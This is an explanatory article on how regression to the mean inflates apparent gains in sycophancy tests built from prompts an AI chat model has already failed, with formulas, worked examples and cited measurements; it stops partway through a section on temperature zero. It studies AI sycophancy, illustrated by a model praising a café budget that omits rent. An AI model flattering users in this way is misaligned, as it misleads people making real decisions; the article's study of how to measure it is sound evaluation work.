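# Regression to the mean in sycophancy tests built from prompts the model has already failed

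## Why a prompt that failed once may pass when it is run again

Sycophancy in an AI chat model is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful to them. To find out whether they have reduced it, developers give the model a set of prompts and count the sycophantic replies. They often build the set from prompts to which the model has already given a sycophantic reply. Some of those prompts will pass on a second run even if the model hasn't changed, a statistical effect called regression to the mean. The resulting drop in failures looks the same as the drop a working fix would produce.

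### Sycophantic replies and the judge

Suppose a user pastes in the budget for a café she wants to open, writes that she is quitting her job tomorrow, and asks whether the numbers look solid. The budget leaves out the rent. The same model can give a sycophantic reply that congratulates her on a careful plan and wishes her luck, or an equally polite and fluent one that points out the missing rent and says the café loses money once she adds it.

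A judge, either a person or a model, labels each reply as sycophantic or not, and a model judge works from written instructions. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of how sycophancy and refusal arise inside language models, the instructions describe a sycophantic reply as one that puts pleasing the user first, through "excessive agreement, praise, and validation". Other researchers define sycophancy differently. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. For example, they reliably recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but not criticism softened to spare the user's feelings. Ye and colleagues also point to two benchmarks with different definitions, one of which ranks Google's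 Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and the other as the least.

Even with an agreed definition, some replies are borderline. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge model against four human annotators on 48 replies, using κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. κ was 0.70 between the judge and the annotators' majority, and averaged 0.63 among the annotators themselves. A "failure" is therefore a failure according to a particular judge, and some replies could have been labelled differently.

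### One prompt, many possible replies

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token is added to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. For the café budget, the reply might begin with "What", as in "What a wonderful plan", or with "Before", as in "Before you quit your job". The rest of the reply has to continue from that word, so one early draw can determine whether the user reads praise or a warning.

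A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding, and the reply varies little or not at all. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects, and they avoided greedy decoding because it can hide this behaviour. If a model gives way in 20% of its replies to a question, its most likely reply still keeps the correct answer, so greedy decoding would give a measured rate of 0%. They instead drew 20 replies to each question at temperature 0.7 and recorded the proportion in which the model gave way.

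That proportion is an estimate of the failure rate of a prompt, written *p*: the probability that one sampled reply to the prompt is sycophantic. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, define the same quantity for failures of any kind. They write the result of reply *j* to prompt *i* as

Y<sub>ij</sub> ~ Bernoulli(p<sub>i</sub>),

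which means that Y<sub>ij</sub> is 1 (a failure) with probability p<sub>i</sub> and 0 (a pass) otherwise, like the toss of a weighted coin. The value of p<sub>i</sub> holds for a fixed model, fixed sampling settings and a fixed judge. Nobody observes it directly. If the café prompt has *p* = 0.4, a tester who runs it today has a 40% chance of a sycophantic reply, and a tester who runs it tomorrow has a 60% chance of a frank one.

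Broadwater and Broadwater also measured how misleading a small number of replies can be. They studied unsafe replies to risky requests rather than sycophancy, but the sampling works the same way. They gave 5,694 prompts to Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model, five times each, and in a separate run 150 times each. The overall share of unsafe replies was 0.63% in both runs, but 84 prompts failed at least once in the first run and 290 in the second. Eight of the original 84 did not fail once in 150 new replies. A tester who had recorded those eight as known failures would have seen them pass repeatedly even though the model had not changed.

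### Why testers keep the failures

Testers reuse prompts that have failed once, even though a single reply depends so much on luck, because ordinary prompts seldom fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, estimates that about 0.056% of turns in ordinary user conversations would potentially break the company's harassment policy. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 turns contains about half a failure on average, and a tester would need nearly 180,000 turns to find 100. Sycophancy may well be more common than harassment, but the same arithmetic applies to any behaviour that most prompts do not provoke.

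Random sets also reach a ceiling. When a model already passes 99% of a test, even a perfect fix can raise its score by only one point. In its safety document for GPT-5, OpenAI explained that it retired an older set of disallowed-content prompts for this reason. Recent models scored close to perfectly, and the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes. OpenAI built the replacement around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. On that harder set, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies in the harassment category were unsafe, which leaves room to measure an improvement. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic.

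In a sycophancy test, the tester usually collects a candidate pool (all the prompts tried before any are chosen) and runs the unmodified model on each prompt. The reply that decides whether a prompt stays is its selection draw. If the judge labels that reply sycophantic, the tester keeps the prompt, which becomes a failure-selected prompt (some researchers say "adversarially filtered"). Otherwise, the tester drops it. A selection draw can consist of several replies, but one is the simplest case. Any reply generated after the list is fixed is a fresh draw.

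*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a knowledge test. The team asked experts for very hard questions and rejected those that leading models could answer. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to human review. When the team ran leading models on the final set of 2,500 questions, the scores were low but not zero. GPT-4o, for example, scored 2.7%. The paper attributes this to "inherent noise in model inference", since a model can guess right on one run and wrong on another. The team kept such questions and cautioned that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

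In *StudentEval* (2023), a benchmark of prompts that students wrote for code-generating models, some prompts recorded as failures went on to produce correct code more than 80% of the time. The paper calls these "cases of bad luck". Luck may not fully explain them, because the benchmark covers several models and a prompt that failed with one may work with another.

### A hundred prompts and no intervention

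The effect is easiest to see when every prompt is equally likely to fail. Suppose a tester runs 100 candidate prompts once each, and each has a failure probability of *p* = 0.4. About 40 fail, and the tester keeps only those. The kept set has a failure rate of 100% on this selection run because every prompt that passed was removed.

The tester runs the 40 kept prompts again. Each still has a 40% chance of failing, so about 16 fail and 24 pass, though the number of failures will commonly vary between 10 and 22 by chance. The failure rate has dropped from 100% to about 40%, even though the model and its settings are the same.

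Running the 60 dropped prompts again as well shows where the drop comes from:

| | Fails on the rerun | Passes on the rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at selection (kept) | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Passed at selection (dropped) | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Whole pool | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Across the whole pool, the model fails 40 prompts on the first run and 40 on the second. Between the runs, 24 prompts change from fail to pass and another 24 change from pass to fail. A tester who reruns only the prompts that failed the first time sees only the first group.

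Suppose the team had added an intervention between the two runs, meaning any change intended to reduce sycophancy, such as a new system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), further training, or a new model version. Even if the intervention had no effect, the team would still see 40 failures become 16 and could report a 60% reduction in good faith. This is the naive comparison, which sets the new results against the selection draws, all of which are failures because the team chose only prompts that had failed.

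The false improvement is not always this large. If 40 of the 100 prompts failed every time and the other 60 never did, the first run would again give 40 failures, but all 40 would fail on the rerun and the score would stay at 100%. Real pools presumably lie between these two cases, and the size of the drop depends on how much failure rates vary between prompts. One run of the pool is not enough to distinguish the two cases, since both produce 40 failures.

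### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when measured again. The name goes back to Francis Galton, whose *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 sets of parents. On average, the children's heights were only two-thirds as far from the population average as their parents' were, so parents three inches above average had children about two inches above it. Galton thought this happened because children also inherit from more distant ancestors, whose heights are average on the whole. But Senn, in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (2011), stresses that the pattern also holds in reverse. Very tall children have parents who are, on average, shorter than they are. Since parents don't inherit height from their children,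 Senn concludes that regression to the mean is a statistical effect and not a genetic one.

The same problem arises in medicine when doctors enrol patients because of one high blood-pressure reading. Senn simulated 1,000 people, each measured twice with no treatment in between. On the first occasion, 285 of them had a high reading (a diastolic pressure of about 95 mmHg or more). A typical trial would call back only those 285. Their average was more than 2 mmHg lower on the second occasion, although the average for all 1,000 had hardly changed. Some of the 285 had long-term high blood pressure, while others had a temporarily high reading that did not recur. Similarly, a prompt selected because the model failed it may have a high failure rate, or the model may have failed it by chance. Only the failure rate carries over when the prompt is run again. Clinical researchers and road-safety engineers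 have developed corrections for this effect.

If the model really changes, *p* changes too. For example, the café prompt might go from drawing flattery 40% of the time to 20%. In regression to the mean, *p* stays the same and only appears to change because the count started at an unrepresentative moment. In a failure-selected set, this looks like an improvement. Programmers use "regression" differently, to mean that a new version of some software actually does worse than the old one at a task. OpenAI uses the word in that sense when it reports that for most of its safety categories "regressions are not statistically significant".

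The intervention and chance can both change the score, and the naive comparison combines their effects. Suppose the intervention works and halves every failure rate in the pool, from 0.4 to 0.2. About 8 of the 40 kept prompts now fail, and the team sees an 80% reduction. Without the intervention, about 16 would have failed, so it accounts for only 8 of the 32 fewer failures, and chance accounts for the other 24. Now suppose the intervention backfires and raises every failure rate to 0.6. About 24 of the 40 prompts fail, so the measured failure rate still drops from 100% to 60%, even though the model has become more sycophantic. The failure rate on a set selected for failure starts at 100% and cannot rise, so a drop alone does not show whether the intervention helped or harmed.

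## How large the false improvement is

How far the score drops by chance depends on the average failure rate of the prompts in the candidate pool and on how much failure rates vary from prompt to prompt. A tester who knows both can calculate what the unmodified model will score, on average, when it runs the selected prompts again.

### The rerun rate, step by step

The model fails each prompt in the candidate pool with some probability *p*. Across the pool, *p* has mean μ and variance σ², the average squared distance between a prompt's *p* and μ. The tester runs every prompt once and keeps the ones the model fails, which on average make up a share μ of the pool.

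A prompt fails on its selection draw and again on a fresh draw with probability *p* × *p* = *p*², provided the two replies are independent. The average of *p*² over the pool is μ² + σ², because the variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. Dividing the share of prompts that fail twice by the share that fail once gives the failure rate of the kept prompts on the rerun:

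(μ² + σ²) / μ = μ + σ²/μ

The term σ²/μ appears because selection depends partly on each prompt's failure rate. A prompt with *p* = 0.8 is four times as likely to get onto the list as one with *p* = 0.2, so the list has more than its share of prompts that fail often, and these still fail often when the tester reruns them.

The two replies are independent only if the rerun starts a new conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven commercial models. When a model's earlier answer to a moral question stayed in the conversation, the model changed it far less often than it would have if each new answer had been an independent draw. The formula therefore doesn't apply when a tester asks the model to "try again" in the same conversation.

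The result is easier to read in terms of repeatability. Across the pool, the single results (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) have a variance of μ(1 − μ). Lasting differences between prompts account for σ² of it, and the luck of each draw accounts for the rest. Repeatability, written ρ, is the lasting share:

ρ = σ² / (μ(1 − μ))

*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) defines repeatability in the same way for repeated measurements of a trait in individuals. Putting σ² = ρμ(1 − μ) into the earlier formula gives

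failure rate on the rerun = μ + ρ(1 − μ)

and, since the selected set started at 100%,

false fall = (1 − ρ)(1 − μ).

The factor 1 − μ is the distance between the selected set's starting score of 100% and the pool's average. On average, chance alone moves the score back toward the pool's average by a fraction 1 − ρ of that distance.

If every prompt has the same *p*, then σ² and ρ are zero and the score returns fully to μ, as it did for the 100 prompts with *p* = 0.4. *A method for quantifying the regression to the mean effect* (Wilson, 2016) gives the example of fair coins, where those that land heads once land heads again only about half the time. If every *p* is instead 0 or 1, then σ² has its maximum value, μ(1 − μ), and ρ = 1, so there is no false fall.

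The false fall is at most 1 − μ on average when the replies are independent and the prompt is unchanged. The correlation between the results of such replies is ρ, which can't be negative because a variance can't be. Other yes-or-no outcomes can regress more than identical coins do. *Regression to the mean for the bivariate binomial distribution* (2019) finds more severe regression when the two measurements are negatively correlated, so that a "yes" the first time makes a "no" more likely the second time.

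The table gives the false fall in percentage points for a few values of μ and ρ, when the tester samples each prompt once and keeps those the model fails.

| | μ = 5% | μ = 25% | μ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 95 | 75 | 50 |
| ρ = 1/3 | 63 | 50 | 33 |
| ρ = 2/3 | 32 | 25 | 17 |
| ρ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a given ρ, the false improvement is larger when failures are rarer. This is a problem because testers select prompts the model has already failed mainly when failures are rare.

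The dropped prompts seem to get worse, because they all passed at selection but fail at a rate of μ(1 − ρ) on the rerun. The gap between the failure rates of kept and dropped prompts shrinks from 100 percentage points on the selection run to ρ on the rerun. This agrees with a general result in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*. If a treatment's effect doesn't depend on the starting value, a plot of each individual's change against that value still has an expected slope of ρ − 1. Such a plot seems to show that the treatment helped the worst cases most, even if it did nothing.

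### A pool of 1,000 prompts

This worked example uses 1,000 candidate prompts whose individual failure rates average 25% and follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, set the curve's shape. Its height at *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>a−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>b−1</sup>, and the average is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses this distribution for language models' failure probabilities across problems. A smaller *a* puts more problems near a failure rate of zero, and a smaller *b* puts more near one. *Quantifying and Estimating Regression to the Mean Effect for Bivariate Beta-Binomial Distribution* (2024) uses the same distribution for how the probability of success varies between subjects, and derives separate expressions for the total change, the part due to regression to the mean and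 the part due to treatment.

In the example, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5. Most prompts then seldom fail and a few fail often. About 40% of them have a failure rate below 10%, about 18% have one above 50%, and only about 1% have one above 90%. The variance is 0.0625, so

ρ = 0.0625 / (0.25 × 0.75) = 1/3.

For any beta distribution, ρ is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). In a real pool, a tester has to estimate ρ from repeated draws.

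When the tester runs all 1,000 prompts once, about 250 fail and go onto the list. On a rerun, the listed prompts fail at a rate of 0.25 + 0.0625/0.25 = 0.5, so about 125 fail again. The failure rate on the list has dropped from 100% to 50% with no change to the model. About 125 of the other 750 prompts also fail when rerun, so the whole pool produces about 250 failures both times.

These are averages, and single runs will differ. The number of kept prompts will usually be about 225 to 275. If 250 are kept, about 110 to 140 of them will usually fail again. A tester who sees 115 failures on one rerun and 135 on another has no evidence that anything changed.

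The list is better than the pool for finding prompts that fail often. Only about 5% of the kept prompts have a failure rate below 10%, compared with 40% of the pool. But about 50 of the 250 kept prompts fail less often than the average prompt in the pool and are on the list because of one unlucky reply. The tester can't identify them from the selection draws, since all 250 have the same record of one failure.

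Real pools may give more repeatable results than the example pool. Huang and Zhang asked each model 21 times whether the action in a short moral story was wrong, before any user pushed back. In the models that a user's opinion later swayed most, between 175 and 223 of the 240 stories got the same verdict all 21 times. In the example pool, only about a quarter of prompts would give 21 identical results. Huang and Zhang's figures describe verdicts rather than sycophantic replies, so they don't supply a value of ρ for a sycophancy test, but they suggest that lasting differences between prompts can be large. A confidently worded opposing opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on stories where a model's own answers were already divided than on stories where they were unanimous.

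The same experiment also produced regression that looks like sycophancy. In some replays, Huang and Zhang inserted an answer that the model gave in only a minority of its draws. After a follow-up message from the user, nine of ten models moved back towards their usual answer, almost regardless of what the message said. Counting changed answers would have made this look like deference to the user, but Huang and Zhang conclude that the changes mostly reflect a return to the model's own distribution of answers. Chance can make a model look better or worse, depending on which replies the tester selected.

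### Searching longer and demanding repeated failures

Some testers try each prompt several times and keep it if any reply is sycophantic. This produces a longer list and a larger false improvement than selecting on a single reply. Others keep a prompt only if every reply is sycophantic, which produces a shorter list and a smaller false improvement.

A standard rule for the beta distribution gives the numbers. If failure rates follow Beta(*a*, *b*) and a prompt then fails *u* times in *m* draws, the failure rates of prompts with that record follow Beta(*a* + *u*, *b* + *m* − *u*). *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) applies the rule to mathematics problems, counting successes instead of failures, to estimate how often a model will solve each problem after a few short attempts. In the 1,000-prompt pool, the average failure rate after *u* failures in *m* draws is

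(0.5 + *u*) / (2 + *m*).

One failure in one draw gives 1.5/3, or 50%, as before. Two in two gives 2.5/4, and three in three gives 3.5/5.

The rule "any failure in two draws" mixes prompts with different records. In the first draw, 250 prompts fail, and these fail 50% of the time on a rerun. The tester then reruns the remaining 750, and about 125 of them fail. These have one pass and one failure each, so their average failure rate is 1.5/4, or 37.5%. The combined list has 375 prompts and an average failure rate of 45.8%.

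| Selection rule | Prompts kept | Failures on the rerun | Failure rate on the rerun | False fall from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure in two draws | 375 | 172 | 45.8% | 54.2 points |
| One failure in one draw | 250 | 125 | 50% | 50 points |
| Two failures in two draws | 125 | 78 | 62.5% | 37.5 points |
| Three failures in three draws | 78 | 55 | 70% | 30 points |

Searching longer lowers the list's failure rate on a rerun because each extra draw can only add prompts that passed every earlier one. Prompts found on the third draw have an average failure rate of 30%, and those found on the tenth average 12.5%. After ten draws, the tester has kept about 664 of the 1,000 prompts, and they fail 35.6% of the time on a rerun. If the search went on forever, the list would include the whole pool and the rerun rate would be the pool's 25%.

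The share of prompts that fail at least once in *k* draws is 1 minus the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) calculates this for the beta distribution, in a study of how often models solve a problem when they have many attempts. For large *k*, the share that has never failed shrinks slowly, in proportion to *k*<sup>−a</sup>. With *a* = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many draws, and about 11% of the pool would still not have failed after 100 draws.

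Broadwater and Broadwater saw the same pattern when they repeated their two runs with Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open model. With five replies per prompt, 771 of the 5,694 prompts produced at least one unsafe reply, and with 150 replies, 1,554 did. The overall share of unsafe replies was nearly the same, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but in the long run it was spread over twice as many prompts. The average failure rate among those prompts was therefore about 55% in the short run and about 28% in the long run. The 55% overestimates how often the 771 prompts would fail if tested again, because it comes from the same five replies used to select them.

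That problem also affects testers who try to be fairer by counting all their selection draws. Under the rule "any failure in two draws", the 375 kept prompts produced 750 selection replies if the tester ran every prompt twice, and about 500 of those were failures. The tester could report a starting failure rate of 67% instead of 100%. The rerun would still give about 46%, a false fall of 21 points. The 67% is too high because most of the passes that would have balanced the count belong to prompts the tester dropped.

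Requiring repeated failures reduces the false fall but doesn't remove it. A prompt with *p* = 0.8 is four times as likely as one with *p* = 0.2 to fail once, 16 times as likely to fail twice in a row, and 64 times as likely to fail three times in a row. Each additional required failure removes more of the prompts that got onto the list by luck, but it also shortens the list quickly. If the tester required ten failures in ten draws, only about 16 prompts would remain, and even those would fail 87.5% of the time on a rerun. The stricter rule also leaves a set that represents the pool less well.

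How much a stricter rule helps depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its variance. If half the prompts in a pool never fail and the other half all have *p* = 0.5, the average failure rate is again 25% and the repeatability is again 1/3. Selecting on one failure in one draw therefore keeps about 250 prompts that fail at 50% on the rerun, as in the beta example. Requiring two failures in two draws would keep about 125 prompts, but they would still fail at 50%, because every prompt that can fail has *p* = 0.5. The formula μ + ρ(1 − μ) holds for any pool when selection uses a single reply. The other rows of the table apply only to the beta distribution with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5.

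Selection also affects outcomes that the tester did not select on. Wilson analysed a study that enrolled women at risk of HIV partly because they reported recent unprotected sex. Over the following 12 months, the share reporting unprotected sex fell by 19 percentage points. The share worried about having enough food fell by 10 points, although food worries were not a condition of enrolment. In Wilson's model, regression can contribute to both falls, but it accounts for less of the change when an outcome is only weakly related to the selection criterion. In a sycophancy test, a tester might select prompts for flattery and then also count how often the model endorses a false claim. If the two tend to occur in the same replies, the count of false endorsements will also fall somewhat on a rerun.

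### Mistakes by the judge

Some of the judge's labels are wrong, and selecting failed prompts favours replies the judge wrongly labelled sycophantic, as well as unlucky replies. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, a guide for epidemiologists, note that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error increases. In a sycophancy test, the judge's wrong labels are part of that error.

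Two numbers describe how often a judge is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of truly sycophantic replies that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the two combine as follows:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose 10% of 1,000 replies are truly sycophantic, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The judge would flag 90 of the 100 sycophantic replies and 45 of the 900 acceptable ones. A third of the 135 flagged replies would therefore be acceptable, even though the judge is right about 94.5% of all replies.

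Suppose the judge scores the same 135 replies again. If its errors are independent between the two rounds, it flags 90% of the 90 truly sycophantic replies, which is 81, and 5% of the 45 acceptable ones, which is about 2. The failure rate drops from 100% to about 62%, even though the replies haven't changed.

The false improvement grows as sycophancy gets rarer. If only 1% of 1,000 replies are sycophantic, the same judge flags 9 of the 10 sycophantic replies and about 50 acceptable ones, so about 85% of the flagged replies were flagged by mistake. A second reading would flag only about 18% of the flagged replies again. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their own judge by having one author label 200 replies without seeing its verdicts. The author judged acceptable about 19% of the replies that the judge had marked as failures, and the judge missed 24% of the failures the author found.

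The 62% figure depends on the judge's errors being independent, an assumption that is often too strong. A judge model at temperature zero will usually give the same label to the same text, so a second reading would repeat its mistakes and the failure rate would stay near 100%. Even a judge that samples its verdicts will tend to mislabel the same difficult replies. Gupta and colleagues found that their judge agreed much better with the human annotators on replies that all four humans had labelled alike, with κ at 0.93 instead of 0.70. So the judge's disagreements with people were concentrated in replies on which people also disagreed with one another.

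In an actual rerun, the model writes new replies and the judge labels them, so chance affects both the replies and the labels. Suppose the failure rates in the 1,000-prompt pool are true rates, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The judge then flags a reply to a prompt with true failure rate *p* with probability 0.05 + 0.85*p*. The average flagged rate is 26.25%, slightly above the true 25%, but the differences between prompts shrink, and repeatability falls from 0.33 to 0.23. After selection on one flagged reply, the rerun rate is 43.5% instead of the 50% expected with an error-free judge, so the judge's errors add 6.5 points to the false improvement.

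This calculation assumes that the judge is equally unreliable on every prompt. If a judge always mistakes appropriate sympathy for flattery in replies to a certain prompt, that prompt will fail on every rerun. Such an error causes no regression and raises the measured repeatability. But the prompt stays on the list of sycophancy failures even though the model's replies to it are fine, so an intervention that reduced sycophancy would have nothing to correct there.

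A tester who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true share of sycophantic replies from the flagged share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For the 1,000 replies with 135 flagged, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10, which is correct. Applied to only the 135 flagged replies with their original labels, the correction gives (1 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 112%, which is impossible. It fails because it relies on the judge's usual error rates, which no longer hold once the tester has used the labels to choose the replies. With labels from an independent second reading of the same 135 replies, it gives (0.617 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 67%, the true share of sycophantic replies among them.

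## Measuring whether sycophantic failures repeat

A tester can measure how much of a failure-selected list is due to luck by running the same prompts twice with the unmodified model. The result reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the variation in replies, and the tester doesn't need to assume a particular distribution of failure rates.

### Two runs of the same prompts

The tester draws a random sample from the candidate pool, runs every prompt in it once, and records which ones fail. She then runs the whole sample again in new conversations. The share of first-run failures that fail again is the failure rate to expect from a list of previously failed prompts when nothing has changed. In the 1,000-prompt example pool, about 125 of the 250 first-run failures fail again, a rerun rate of about 50%.

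The formula for the rerun rate, turned around, gives the repeatability:

ρ = (rerun rate − μ) / (1 − μ) = (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1/3

Everything else has to stay the same between the two runs: the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the judge and the exact wording. Even small changes in wording can matter. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection into the original question and reworded it slightly. On the same 36 questions, one small model then gave in to the user 19 percentage points more often, and another gave in 8 points less often.

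Rerunning the whole sample, not only the failures, can help show whether something other than luck changed the results. If nothing has changed, about as many prompts should go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. In the example, each group has about 125 prompts, and the two counts will usually differ by no more than about 31 by chance. A larger gap suggests a real change, such as the provider updating the model.

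The measured rerun rate is more precise when there are more first-run failures. With 250 failures, it will usually be within about 6 points of the true rate. With 50, the margin is about 14 points, which is too wide to tell a false fall of 40 points from one of 50. If only 5% of prompts fail, the tester has to run 1,000 prompts to get 50 failures.

### What further draws add

With more than two replies per prompt, the tester can compare every pair of replies to the same prompt. If prompt *i* fails *x*<sub>i</sub> times in *m* replies, both replies fail in this share of its pairs:

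*x*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> − 1) / (*m*(*m* − 1))

The average of this share over the sample estimates the average of *p*², which is μ² + σ². Dividing the sample average by the overall failure rate gives the rerun rate. Subtracting μ² from the same sample average gives σ², and dividing σ² by μ(1 − μ) gives ρ. With two replies per prompt, the sample average is the fraction of prompts that fail both times.

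A tempting shortcut is to work out each prompt's observed failure rate and use the variance of those rates as σ². This overstates the repeatability, because the observed rates contain luck of their own and spread out more than the true ones:

variance of observed rates = σ² + (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) / *m*

With five replies per prompt, the variance in the example pool would be 0.0625 + 0.125/5 = 0.0875. A tester who took this for σ² would calculate ρ as 0.47 instead of 0.33 and expect 60% of the failures to repeat. When only 50% did, she would credit the intervention with a drop of 10 percentage points that came from chance.

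Published reliability figures can lead to the same mistake, because many of them describe an average over several replies, while a tester who selects prompts based on one reply needs the reliability of a single reply. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average of *m* replies as *m*ρ / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of a single reply. If ρ is 1/3, the average of ten replies has a reliability of 0.83.

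A third reply also shows whether a stricter selection rule would help. The tester can take the prompts that failed twice and count how many fail a third time. This would be 62.5% in the example pool, but only 50% in the pool where half the prompts never fail.

### Separating the judge from the replies

The rerun rate doesn't show how much of the change comes from the new replies and how much from the judge. To separate the two, the tester saves the first-run replies and has the judge label them again.

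The table shows the expected result for the example pool and the judge described earlier, which catches 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. This judge flags about 262 of the 1,000 first-run replies. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one reading to the next.

| What the judge labels the second time | Flagged again | Share of the first 262 |
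|---|---|---|
| The same replies | 204 | 78% |
| New replies to the same prompts | 114 | 43.5% |

The judge's inconsistency accounts for 22 points of the fall, and the new replies for another 34. A perfect judge would reduce the fall by less than 22 points, from 56.5 to 50, because many of the prompts that the judge flagged by mistake would have passed on a new reply anyway.

If the judge gives every text the same label both times, the whole fall in the failure rate comes from differences between the model's replies. The labels may still be wrong, and the only way to check is to compare them with careful human labels.

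Most published agreement figures compare different judges. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), for example, three annotators independently classified 48 conversations as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate. Pairs of annotators agreed 86.1% of the time, and Krippendorff's α, which allows for chance agreement as κ does, was 0.67. These figures roughly indicate how much labels could change if a tester switched judges between two runs, but they don't measure how consistently one judge would label the same reply.

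### Measured values for exam questions and mathematics

Researchers have measured repeatability on questions with known right answers, which take little judgement to mark. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave four small open models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. The reliability of a single answer, which corresponds to ρ, was 0.735 for Llama 3.1, 0.780 for Llama 3, 0.894 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.958 for Qwen 3.

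These values are far above the 1/3 in the example pool. Llama 3 got 906 of the questions wrong all ten times and 524 right all ten times, so about 72% of the questions gave ten identical results. In the example pool, only about 35% of prompts would do so.

With repeatability this high, the false improvement can be small. Suppose a tester had kept the questions that Llama 3.1 got wrong on one attempt. It was wrong 61.4% of the time overall, so the formula gives

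false fall = (1 − 0.735) × (1 − 0.614) = 0.10.

The failure rate would drop from 100% to about 90% on a rerun. For Qwen 3, the same formula gives a drop of 2 points. Both drops are calculated from Cacioli's figures, and nobody has measured them directly.

The drop for Llama 3.1 is small partly because the model gets most of the questions wrong, so the pool's average failure rate is already fairly close to 100%. With the same ρ and a failure rate of 5%, the drop would be 25 points. Cacioli also reports the reliability of ten-answer averages, which is 0.966 for Llama 3.1. Using that figure in the formula would give an expected drop of about 1 point instead of 10.

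Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 with its successor, Llama 3.1, shows how selecting questions by past performance can distort results. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Cacioli excluded questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the remaining questions, Llama 3 had answered 454 correctly at most 20% of the time. Among these, 163 improved by more than sampling noise would explain, and none got worse. Of the 187 it had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Testing only the first group would have shown a large improvement, while testing only the second would have shown a large decline. Cacioli attributes this pattern to regression towards the middle, since questions near the bottom can only go up and questions near the top can only go down.

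Even a long record of failure doesn't rule out a later success. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to Qwen3-8B, the Qwen 3 model that Cacioli tested, and drew 128 answers to each. The model missed 25 of the problems every time. When the team drew another 128 answers to each problem, with no training in between, the model solved 7 of those 25 at least once. Across the 110 ordered pairs of the team's eleven such evaluations, the model solved 17.6% of the problems it had missed every time in the first evaluation of the pair, with a range from 0% to 36%.

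Some researchers treat a first success of this kind as evidence that training has given a model a new ability. By that measure, two methods of training Qwen3-8B on its own answers scored between 17% and 36%, within the range the untrained model produced by chance.

The 17.6% counts any problem with at least one success in 128 new answers, so it is higher than the pass rate on a single rerun. In the first comparison, the model solved each of the seven problems exactly once, giving 7 right answers out of 3,200, or about 0.2%. A tester who reran the 25 problems once each would probably have seen no passes. Requiring many failures makes the false improvement small when the tester compares failure rates, but it doesn't help a tester who tries each prompt many times and calls it fixed after a single pass.

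Xu and colleagues also warn against measuring the effect of chance only once. They tried a stricter rule, which counted a problem as newly solved only if the model got it right at least twice. The untrained model scored zero in the first comparison, which suggested that the rule had eliminated the effect of chance, but the model scored 5.8% over all 110 comparisons. Estimates from only four evaluations still ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the team used.

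### Temperature zero does not remove the luck

Greedy decoding should in principle give the same reply every time. Xu and colleagues tested this by running 200 problems from the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark twice. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 answers changed between right and wrong. When they sent the requests one at a time, 4 changed.

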